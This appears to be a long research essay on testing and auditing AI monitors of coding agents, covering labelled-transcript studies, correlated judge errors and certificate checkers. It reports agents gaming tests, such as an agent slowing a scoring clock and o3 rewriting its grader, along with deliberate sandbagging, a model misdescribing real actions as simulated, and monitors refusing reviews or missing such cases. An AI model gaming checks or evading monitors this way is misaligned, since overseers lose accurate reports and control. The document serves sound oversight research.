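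In an altered-item test, an auditor takes a case that people have verified as correct, changes one fact in it, and gives the monitor the two versions in separate sessions. If the monitor reliably flags the altered version and clears the original, the changed fact must account for the difference, because everything else is the same. To test a monitor of coding agents, for example, an auditor could take a transcript of an agent deleting a temporary folder and change the command to delete a production database.

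Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tested ChatGPT on verified results from an organic chemistry experiment and five altered versions of them. Given a routine request to evaluate the results, the model caught three of the five changes. It caught the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. A monitor in live use gets no such hint, so three out of five is the relevant figure. In one of the two cases caught after the hint, the model noticed a wrong unit but kept a false conclusion it had drawn from that unit, so an auditor should score detection and repair separately. The model also raised speculative doubts about the verified results, which a test using only altered versions would not have revealed.

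The pilot is too small to show much about ChatGPT, because three out of five fits a true detection rate from about 15% to 95%. Three of the altered versions also changed more than the one intended fact. The design is more useful than the result, and looser forms of it can be used at scale. *releasing benign trajectories for monitoringbench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers 550 harmless transcripts to accompany 550 violating ones, with the same tasks, format and model. Without this matching, a monitor could score well by recognising the style of the constructed transcripts.

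### METR's labelled transcripts and the rerun

The evaluation organisation METR (2025) had started using AI monitors to look for behaviour that could spoil its tests of other models, but had no known answers to check the monitors against. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. The labels mainly concern reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a good score) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

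METR found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking by looking into anomalous scores, searching for keywords and having AI classify transcripts. People then reviewed every case. Unprompted sandbagging was much harder to find, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or otherwise hold back, which produced 1,505 runs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have revealed the answer to the monitor. METR had another model edit the mentions out, and put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same process so that the monitor could not identify sandbagging by signs of editing.

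People also confirmed 1,014 runs as harmless. METR presumes that another 8,229 are harmless but estimates that 6% of them have the wrong label. On those runs, even a perfect monitor would appear to exceed the 5% false-alarm rate that METR thinks its staff could handle. METR reasonably measured its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Because there were few cases of reward hacking, the 87% figure is uncertain by six or seven percentage points. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect, probably because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one.

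The monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, slowed down the scoring program's clock so that its own program would appear a thousand times faster. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR also found that monitors seldom gave scores between 0 and 10. Lowering the threshold would do little to catch a case scored 0.

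In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests a year later. They were responding to METR's investigation of an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators faced about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that its analysis agents could have made errors it had not caught, and that one model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

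The rerun used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (98% for GPT-5) and around 80% of the sandbagging (with a range of 71 to 81%). GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor overall, so the rise from 87% to 98% on reward hacking is probably partly due to differences in the test, such as which transcripts it included. The newer models hardly improved the detection of sandbagging.

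Every model in the rerun flagged a case in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. The agent had described this plan openly in its reasoning. The monitors missed some subtler cases.

Two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, so the study has no detection rates for them. Hall and Thompson suspected that different instructions would have prevented the refusals, but stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Refusals would also be a problem in live use, because software that passes on only flags would treat a refusal like a clearance.

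### Measuring how common a behaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Catching the last few violations requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms, and their number grows with the volume of traffic. According to OpenTools, the study's figure was 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that figure is based on a 5% false-alarm rate, about 3% of the transcripts must contain misbehaviour. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every 98 real catches.

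An estimate of prevalence can tolerate these errors because the auditor only has to correct the total. Suppose a monitor with 87% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 21.4% of sessions. The Rogan and Gladen correction then gives a true rate of 20%. If the false-alarm rate is really 4%, the true rate is 21%, so the mistake hardly matters. In the running example, a far smaller mistake ruins the estimate. The estimate therefore tolerates errors well for fairly common behaviour, but much less well for the rare violations that overseers worry about most.

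Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges on 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in around 2% of them and severe attempts to avoid monitoring in about as many. That is roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour, few enough for people to read them all. Reading them would remove the false alarms from the estimates, but the estimates would still leave out any cases the judges missed.

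### What companies publish about their tests

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), argues that outsiders cannot judge the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI from the tests the companies have published. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged constructed violations, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. Reviewers may also fail to act on some of the flags they see. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 violations, a filter keeps 60% of the flags and reviewers act on 80% of those, the company responds to about 43 of the 100 violations.

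OpenAI's monitor flagged everything employees reported, but GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose half of all violations are obvious, and the monitor catches all of these but only 40% of the others. It would still flag everything employees reported, but it would catch only 70% of all violations.

GovAI recommends that companies:

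1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of constructed violations the whole pipeline sends to a human;
3. report what fraction of those the human reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect a violation;
5. make constructed violations similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out, because otherwise the second and third figures are uninformative.

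Anthropic's August figures on coverage partly provide the first of these. Over three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each had a researcher on site at OpenAI to examine its monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed, although the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. An arrangement like this can improve the monitoring considerably without giving the public any of GovAI's figures.

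### When test cases differ from live work

GovAI's last recommendation is the hardest to carry out. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used. They measured miss rates from under 1% to 23% on the same tasks, depending on how they constructed the violations. Anyone who relies on one of these numbers has to explain why its test cases resemble what an agent would really do. Griffin and colleagues call this explanation a legitimacy argument, and they say no one has yet solved how to make a convincing one.

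Companies often argue that their test is harder than real life, so a monitor that passes should do at least as well in use. This argument is hard to make convincing, because the company can dismiss the cases in a very hard test as unrealistic if the monitor fails, and nobody can be sure that an easier test was hard enough if the monitor passes.

The way researchers construct a transcript also leaves traces in it. An agent instructed to pursue a "side task" tends to use that phrase, and once researchers remove the instructions, the transcript shows an agent working on a side task that nobody requested. Monitors often quote the phrase when they flag such transcripts, so the test partly measures how well they detect odd wording. Other traces made violations harder to detect, so an auditor can't assume that the bias always runs in the same direction.

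Real incidents can have features that no test designer thought of. Anthropic re-ran its offline monitoring on an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 acted on a real system while describing it as simulated. The monitoring flagged around 1% of the actions with the agent's reasoning included and about 50% without it, apparently because it relied on the agent's account of the situation. Griffin and colleagues knew of no published test whose cases contained reasoning of this kind.

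Monitors might also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) notes that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship model showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Both observations are about models being evaluated, and it is less clear whether a model acting as a monitor looks harder at a case that seems artificial. If it does, the tests will overstate its sensitivity to real cases. An auditor can reduce this risk by sending test cases through the live pipeline rarely, one at a time and in the usual format.

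Even a realistic test goes out of date. When a company replaces the agent, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them, according to Help Net Security's account of the Oxford and SaferAI analysis. Staff also tend to delete rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule against a rare violation may have flagged nothing because the violation hasn't occurred yet, and a known-answer test could show whether the rule works before anyone deletes it.

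Test collections age in the same way. All of MALT's constructed sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the October 2026 rerun measured how well newer monitors detect an old model's behaviour. Newer monitors' training data may also have included published test cases. METR withheld about 3,700 of its transcripts partly to guard against this.

### Tracing known defects back to the review

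Sometimes the right answer becomes known only later, when someone finds a defect. Chan and colleagues propose that companies conduct oversight retrospectives, which trace defects in AI-generated research and development work back to the reviews that missed them. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record what kind of human review the item received and how much AI helped with that review. It would also record each defect's nature and severity, and whether it was found during review, between review and release, or after release. The company would then report the share of items with defects and the time to discovery, broken down by severity.

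The same records can test a monitor. If a defect surfaces in work the monitor had cleared, the company has found a real miss and can examine the input the monitor received. Nobody constructed the case, so its realism isn't in doubt.

The record still omits any defect that later testing also misses. Chan and colleagues warn that existing quality checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors. Anthropic's monitoring of model training reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), but hacks that nobody has found could well be harder for the monitor to detect as well. Chan and colleagues also rank retrospectives as the most demanding of their measures of oversight, partly because experts can disagree about what counts as a defect in complicated research. A rising defect rate could mean that the agents are making more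 errors rather than that the reviews have got worse.

### Whether a good record justifies trust

An overseer who relies on any of these tests trusts a process because of its results. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of trust for scientific computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Nobody can survey every step of a large simulation, so scientists cannot justify its results by following the calculation. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against known solutions, comparing it with other models, looking at the successes and failures of earlier simulations, and consulting experts.

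Known-answer tests would be the natural evidence that a monitor is reliable. A chemist can trust an instrument that reads known samples correctly without knowing how its electronics work, and understanding a monitor's reasoning likewise does not seem strictly necessary. An overseer with good test results and no insight into the reasoning would be in a better position than one who could follow the reasoning but had never checked the verdicts.

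The objection is that a monitor's record on some kinds of case may not show how reliable it is on others. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. The process behind a single judgement belongs to many types, and some types are more reliable than others. Suppose a monitor clears a training run that an agent has sabotaged. The monitor might be right about 99% of all actions and 87% of reward hacks, while its accuracy on sabotage is unknown. Its good overall record then gives little reason to trust its verdict on this run.

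Engineers can partly answer this objection for scientific simulations. The equations of airflow hold for new wings as well as old ones, so if a simulation was accurate on tested shapes, engineers have a reason to expect it to be accurate on untested ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a monitor flags what it flags, so overseers have to judge whether a new case resembles the tested ones without knowing which features the monitor responds to. The objection is therefore stronger against monitors than against simulations.

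This leaves room for a limited form of reliabilism, in which test results can justify relying on a monitor for the kinds of violation that the tests sampled, as long as someone repeats the tests when the agent or the monitor changes. A long period of use adds evidence only through the verdicts that somebody checked. MALT has no unprompted examples of the most severe kinds of sandbagging, so trust in a monitor's verdicts on them depends on constructed cases and on how good the argument is that those cases resemble real ones.

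## Using a second monitor to check the first

A second monitor can judge every case the first one judged, which no human team could do. But when violations are rare, two monitors will agree on nearly every case, even if neither is good at detecting them. In the running example, a program that flagged a random 1% of actions would agree with the monitor on 98% of them. How much an overseer can learn from agreement depends on whether the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

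### What agreement is worth

Suppose the second monitor has the same error rates as the first, so it misses 10% of violations and flags 1% of harmless actions. If the two make their errors independently, the second misses only a tenth of the violations that the first missed, and together they miss 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, together they still miss 10%, and the second monitor has added nothing. In general, if both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about a case is

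e² + ρe(1 − e)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 among three leading models. The middle column below uses that figure, on the assumption that it holds for both misses and false alarms.

| 100,000 actions, 100 violations | Independent errors | Correlation 0.56 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that both monitors miss | 1 | 6 | 10 |
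| Actions that both flag | 91 | 650 | 1,089 |
| Share of these that are violations | 89% | 13% | 8% |
| Actions on which they disagree | 1,996 | 878 | 0 |

A flag from both monitors is strong evidence of a violation if their errors are independent, but it is only slightly better evidence than a flag from one if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

Disagreement between two monitors is easier to interpret than agreement, because one of them must be wrong. A low rate of disagreement could mean that both are accurate or that both make the same errors.

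### Estimating error rates without human labels

An overseer generally can't work out two monitors' error rates from their verdicts alone. The verdicts yield three numbers (how often each monitor flags, and how often both do), but there are five unknowns: the base rate and each monitor's sensitivity and specificity.

Three monitors yield seven numbers for seven unknowns, and Ameur and colleagues give the solution. It requires the monitors to be independent given the case, meaning that among similar cases with the same right answer, one monitor's error tells you nothing about another's. Any tendency of two monitors to flag the same actions then comes only from the real violations. Let θ be the base rate and J a monitor's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The covariance between the verdicts of monitors 1 and 2 is

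c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) J₁J₂

and likewise for the other pairs. The three-way version, which is the average product of all three monitors' deviations from their own flag rates, is

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J₁J₂J₃

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the Js and leaves (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)], which depends only on the base rate θ. The sign of T shows whether θ is above or below one half. Once θ is known, the covariances give each J, and the flag rates then give each monitor's sensitivity and specificity. The method requires all three monitors to do better than chance.

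Seven numbers fit seven unknowns exactly, so no data is left to test whether the monitors are independent. If they aren't, the method gives a wrong answer with no warning. Suppose three monitors with the example's error rates all miss the same 10 violations. The method then reports about 90 violations (the true number is 100) and nearly perfect sensitivity (the true figure is 90%). If half of each monitor's false alarms instead come from harmless actions that all three flag, the method reports about 600 violations and puts each monitor's sensitivity at 98.6%. In both cases, the shared errors make the monitors look better than they are.

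Real judges seem to be far from independent. The analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between judges on AgentRewardBench runs of similar length with the same right answer, where independent judges would score 0. Two of the judges were built on the same underlying model, so a more varied set might score lower. But in Ameur and colleagues' own simulation, even a dependence of 0.23 quadrupled the typical error of the estimate made without labels, from 0.0085 to 0.034. The error of an estimate from a random human audit of 10% of the cases stayed below 0.01.

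An overseer who can put a limit on the dependence can report a range instead of a single figure. In one of the simulated examples, the range was 41% to 60% and the true rate was 52.5%. The limit has to come from outside the three monitors' verdicts, most naturally from human labels, but an overseer who has those labels could use them to estimate the rate directly.

### How often models make the same mistakes

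In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than chance would predict. Correcting for chance is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers.

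Newer models fit this pattern. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across a larger set of six models, judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with one another (0.40). Buying the second monitor from another company therefore doesn't ensure that it is independent of the first. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation on this benchmark. The models were judging quality, and nobody knows whether monitors looking for violations would be more correlated or less.

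Adding more judges helps less and less. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula puts the number of independent judges that would carry the same information at

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of this kind could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of these answers may be defensible, since the right answer was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many of the items. But a test on ordinary preference judgements gave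 a similar result, equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

Majority voting can make a shared error worse, though it improves results where the monitors are already good. If each of five monitors catches a kind of violation only 30% of the time, a majority of them catches just 16%, even if their verdicts on these cases are otherwise independent. If each catches 90%, the majority catches 99%. On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

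Weaker models can add independence, because their errors differ from those of strong models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A weaker monitor may be a useful check on a stronger one, but it probably shouldn't get an equal vote.

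Similar models also tend to notice the same problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, pairing each comment in one review with each comment in another. For two AI reviewers, 20.9% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. This sixfold gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, and shorter reviews produce a higher percentage of matching pairs. On average, an AI reviewer's comment had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review, while a human's comment had about 0.3 in another human's, so the gap is closer to threefold. A second AI reviewer therefore still adds much less than a second person would.

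### Models that judge their own or related work

The second monitor may also resemble the agent whose work it examines. Goel and colleagues found that, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67%.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no model judged its own output, but models from four open-weight families still favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.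 Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

Other studies suggest that favouritism matters less than these results imply. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested 37,448 pairs of answers and found that only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded a control baseline. The rest could be ordinary errors of judgement. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond on child-safety topics, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own families.

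Why a monitor clears unsafe commands from its own model may not matter much for an audit. A model that wrongly believes a command is safe will tend to run it as an agent and clear it as a monitor, even if it has no preference for its own work. Hiding or changing the author's name would not correct that belief.

A company that uses the same model as agent and monitor should at least start the monitor in a new conversation, to counter one form of leniency. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. For code patches, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Merely telling the model that it had written the code did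 not have this effect. The bias was much weaker or absent on stored examples by other authors, so a known-answer test that uses such examples can make self-review look more reliable than it is.

### Whether every monitor needs another

A second monitor whose reasoning people can't follow needs checking for the same reason as the first, and so does a third monitor added to check the second. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence, as correlated blind spots propagate".

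The regress would do little harm if the monitors' errors were independent, since three monitors that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 0.1%. But if every available model misses the same 5% of violations, adding monitors cannot reduce the misses below 5%. Comparing their verdicts would not reveal the problem either, because all the monitors would agree on those cases.

The usual reply is that people can do the final check. An overseer can treat all the monitors as a single monitor and have people judge a small random sample of its final verdicts. The resulting estimate of accuracy depends on how the cases were drawn and on the reviewers being right, but not on any assumption about how the monitors' errors are related.

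This seems right about overall error rates, although a small sample still gives only a loose bound on the rate of rare misses. The people checking the sample can also be wrong, so the reply works only where we have some independent reason to trust their judgement more than the monitors'. It does not end the regress on questions that nobody can judge reliably.

### Rewarding agreement or checking at random

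Teachers who let students grade one another's essays face a similar choice. They can reward graders whose marks agree, which is called peer prediction, or spot-check some of the marks against those of a trusted teaching assistant. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that spot-checks alone can require fewer trusted marks than spot-checks combined with rewards for agreement.

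Graders who are rewarded for agreeing can do so without reading carefully, for example by marking every essay on its length. Suppose careful reading takes 1 point of effort, and a careful mark earns 10 points more than a mark based on length when the assistant checks the essay. If unchecked essays earn a fixed reward, checking 10% of essays is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other graders do. Now suppose the teacher instead awards 4 points for each unchecked essay on which two graders agree. Graders who go by length always agree, while careful graders agree 80% of the time. Graders are then better off all reading carefully than all going by length only if the assistant checks at least 17% of the essays.

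Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends on fixed payments for each task and on careless graders agreeing perfectly. When their simulations paid graders by rank, a simple reward for agreement could motivate effort better than checking 60% of the tasks. However, their simulated graders made independent errors, and they accept that easily observed features like length could be a serious problem for rewards based on agreement.

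The theorem doesn't directly apply to monitors, because they don't save effort the way students do. But a company that trained or selected monitors for agreement with other monitors would favour those that shared the others' errors. If most of its monitors were more likely to approve outputs with a confident tone, a new monitor whose verdicts didn't depend on tone would score worse for disagreeing with them. Scoring the new monitor against a random sample of human verdicts avoids this problem.

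### Deciding what people should read first

A second monitor is more useful for choosing which cases people read than for confirming verdicts, and it still helps with that choice when the two monitors are fairly correlated. At a correlation of 0.56, the two monitors in the example both flag 650 actions, and 86 of these are violations. Reading only those 650 would find nearly as many violations as reading all 1,089 of the first monitor's flags, with 40% less reading.

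The second monitor also helps to find violations that the first one missed. It flags 439 actions that the first monitor cleared, including 4 of the 10 missed violations. A person could read all 439 in about 73 hours at ten minutes each, whereas a random search would need about 25,600 rereads for a 95% chance of finding even one missed violation. If the second monitor turns out to be poor, the company loses some reading time, but no verdict changes without a person's judgement. A random sample can still turn up the six violations that both monitors cleared, so some of the human reading time should be spent on random checks.

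AI reviewers can also point people to problems they would otherwise overlook. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' comments had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper, and experts judged 82% of those comments correct.

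## Verdicts that come with a proof

Spot-checks, known-answer tests and second monitors estimate how often a monitor is right, but they can't show that a particular verdict is right. For some kinds of verdict, the monitor can show this by attaching a certificate, which is data that a simple program (the checker) can use to confirm the verdict. An overseer who trusts the checker can then accept the verdict without trusting the monitor or following its reasoning.

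### Answers with certificates

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, and its user has to trust that y is correct. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w, often called a witness. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes a checker that receives x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x. The checker also rejects a correct answer if w fails to prove it, so a rejection doesn't show that y is wrong.

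Suppose a company runs its agents on two servers and has a list of pairs of agents that must not share a server. A monitor must decide whether any arrangement satisfies the list. If we draw each agent as a point and each forbidden pair as a line between two points, the question becomes whether we can colour every point red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one.

If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring. The checker goes through the lines once and confirms that the two ends of each have different colours. If the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed loop of an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need the opposite colour from the one it has. The smallest case is three agents that all conflict with one another. The checker only has to confirm that the lines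 form a closed loop, that each is on the list and that there is an odd number of them.

Producing these certificates takes hardly any extra work. The usual algorithm colours one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on. If it finds a line whose ends have the same colour, it traces both ends back to the point where their paths meet. The two paths are both even or both odd in length, so together with that line they form an odd cycle.

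The people relying on a certificate also need to understand why it proves the answer. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A program can attach the numbers 4 and −5 to this answer as a certificate, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms this equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. Anyone who understands this argument can use the checker for every pair of numbers, without knowing how the program finds the certificates.

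From about 1995, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher rebuilt the software library LEDA on this principle. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow recall in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) that some of LEDA's early programs were wrong. One of them sometimes reported that a network could not be drawn without crossing lines when it could. After the rebuild, users found no errors in the library's graph programs during several years of heavy use.

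### When the answer is that no solution exists

Both certificates in the two-server example are short, but many problems have a short certificate for only one of the two answers. Engineers reduce many questions about software and security to logical satisfiability, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values of variables that meet every condition in a formula. If the solver finds such values, it can print them, and a checker can verify them by substituting them into the formula.

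If no values work, the solver has nothing to print. Even 100 variables have about 10^30 possible combinations, far too many for a checker to try. The solver instead has to supply a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof that no values satisfy all four conditions has two steps. Step 5 shows that x is true, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 shows the contradiction, because with x true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 fails. Each step in the file lists the earlier lines it depends on, in the order the checker needs them, so the checker never has to search and can stay simple.

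Proof-logging solvers write down such steps as they work. The largest proof in one of Philipp's test sets was 4.6 gigabytes. A problem that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled in 2016 shows how much larger a proof of "no" can be than a proof of "yes". They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². For n = 7,824 the answer is yes, and a list of which group each number belongs to proves it. For n = 7,825 the answer is no, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

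The same imbalance appears when programs compare networks. A program can prove that two networks have the same structure by listing which point of one corresponds to which point of the other, but there is no equally obvious way to prove that they differ. Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023) therefore had to design a special format for such proofs in *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*. Their program converts each network to a standard form and records steps that prove the conversion correct. Two networks differ in structure exactly when their standard forms differ.

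### What flags and clearances have to prove

A flag is usually a claim that something happened, so it can include the evidence. A clearance is usually a claim that nothing of a certain kind happened anywhere in the session, which no single line of the log can establish. In a session of 4,000 actions, a single violation makes a clearance wrong. Correct clearances are therefore hard to certify individually, and wrong ones are hard to find by sampling because they are rare.

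The difficulty comes from the form of the claim, though, and some flags assert an absence while some clearances assert that something exists:

| Verdict | What it claims | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag: the agent deleted a production database | A command exists | The command |
| Clearance: the agent never wrote to a production database | No such command exists | An argument covering the whole log |
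| Flag: the agent never ran the required tests | No test run exists | An argument covering the whole log |
| Clearance: a manager approved the deletion | An approval exists | The approval |

Patent law has a similar reversal. A product infringes a patent claim only if it has every element the claim lists. Someone who accuses a product of infringement has to produce evidence for every element, while someone who clears it needs to show only that one element is missing.

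Companies can sometimes take advantage of this when they write their rules. A company can block every deletion that doesn't carry a signed approval, instead of asking a monitor to confirm that no deletion in a session was unauthorised. The agent then has to present an approval before it deletes anything, and a simple program can check the signature.

### Checking the checkers

A certificate can be trusted only if the checker that accepts it is correct, and even a short checker can contain a mistake. Mehlhorn used to argue that people could assume checkers were correct because they were such simple programs. That was nearly right, but it failed for a LEDA program that finds the largest possible set of lines in a network with no two sharing an endpoint. The algorithm and its implementation take 15 pages to describe, and the checker takes one. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the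 checker correct, they found a mistake that several people had presumably missed when reading that page. The checker never confirmed that the lines in the answer belonged to the network.

This kind of proof, called formal verification, shows that a program meets a precise specification, and another program confirms each step. Verifying a one-page checker is much easier than verifying the algorithm that produces the answers. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that the same group estimated that verifying LEDA's 330-line program for this problem would take several person-years.

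AI has made this work much easier. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for several kinds of solver, and no person reviewed the code or the proofs. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers. They derived one from a proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small core program confirms every step. They wrote the other in the programming language Rust for speed and verified it with Verus. Verus relies on a solver, z3, so Philipp modified z3 to produce certificates for its answers. The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to z3. This check isn't circular, because for every query at least one of the accepting checkers did not depend on Verus. On large proofs, the Rust checker for satisfiability was about as fast as the fastest unverified one.

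The verified checkers also exposed errors in established tools. One existing checker accepted a proof that declared a contradiction without any supporting steps. Another misread the number −010 as −8 because of the leading zero, and so found a contradiction in a formula that has a solution. Several solvers, including z3, sometimes reported that no solution existed when one did.

Even a verified checker can be wrong in ways its proof doesn't cover. At first, the verification of Philipp's fast checkers covered the decision to accept or reject but not the code that printed it. In one test, a checker with its two exits swapped still passed Verus, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected. The agents then extended the verification to cover which exit the program takes. The few lines that print the result are still not covered by any proof.

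### Checking a computation at random

Checkers don't always have to go through a whole computation. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in 1977 that a random test can confirm the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices) with far less work than multiplying them again. Suppose a program claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker:

1. picks a column r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability;
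2. multiplies B by r, and then A by the result, to get A(Br);
3. multiplies C by r to get Cr;
4. accepts if A(Br) and Cr are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about n² multiplications, so the test takes about 3n², while multiplying two matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³. If the product is right, the test always accepts.

If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d times the j-th random bit, plus terms that depend only on the other bits. Whatever the other bits are, changing the j-th bit from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d, so at most one of the bit's two values can make that entry zero. The test therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most one half.

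For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The right product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns 51 as the last entry. There are four possible columns r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

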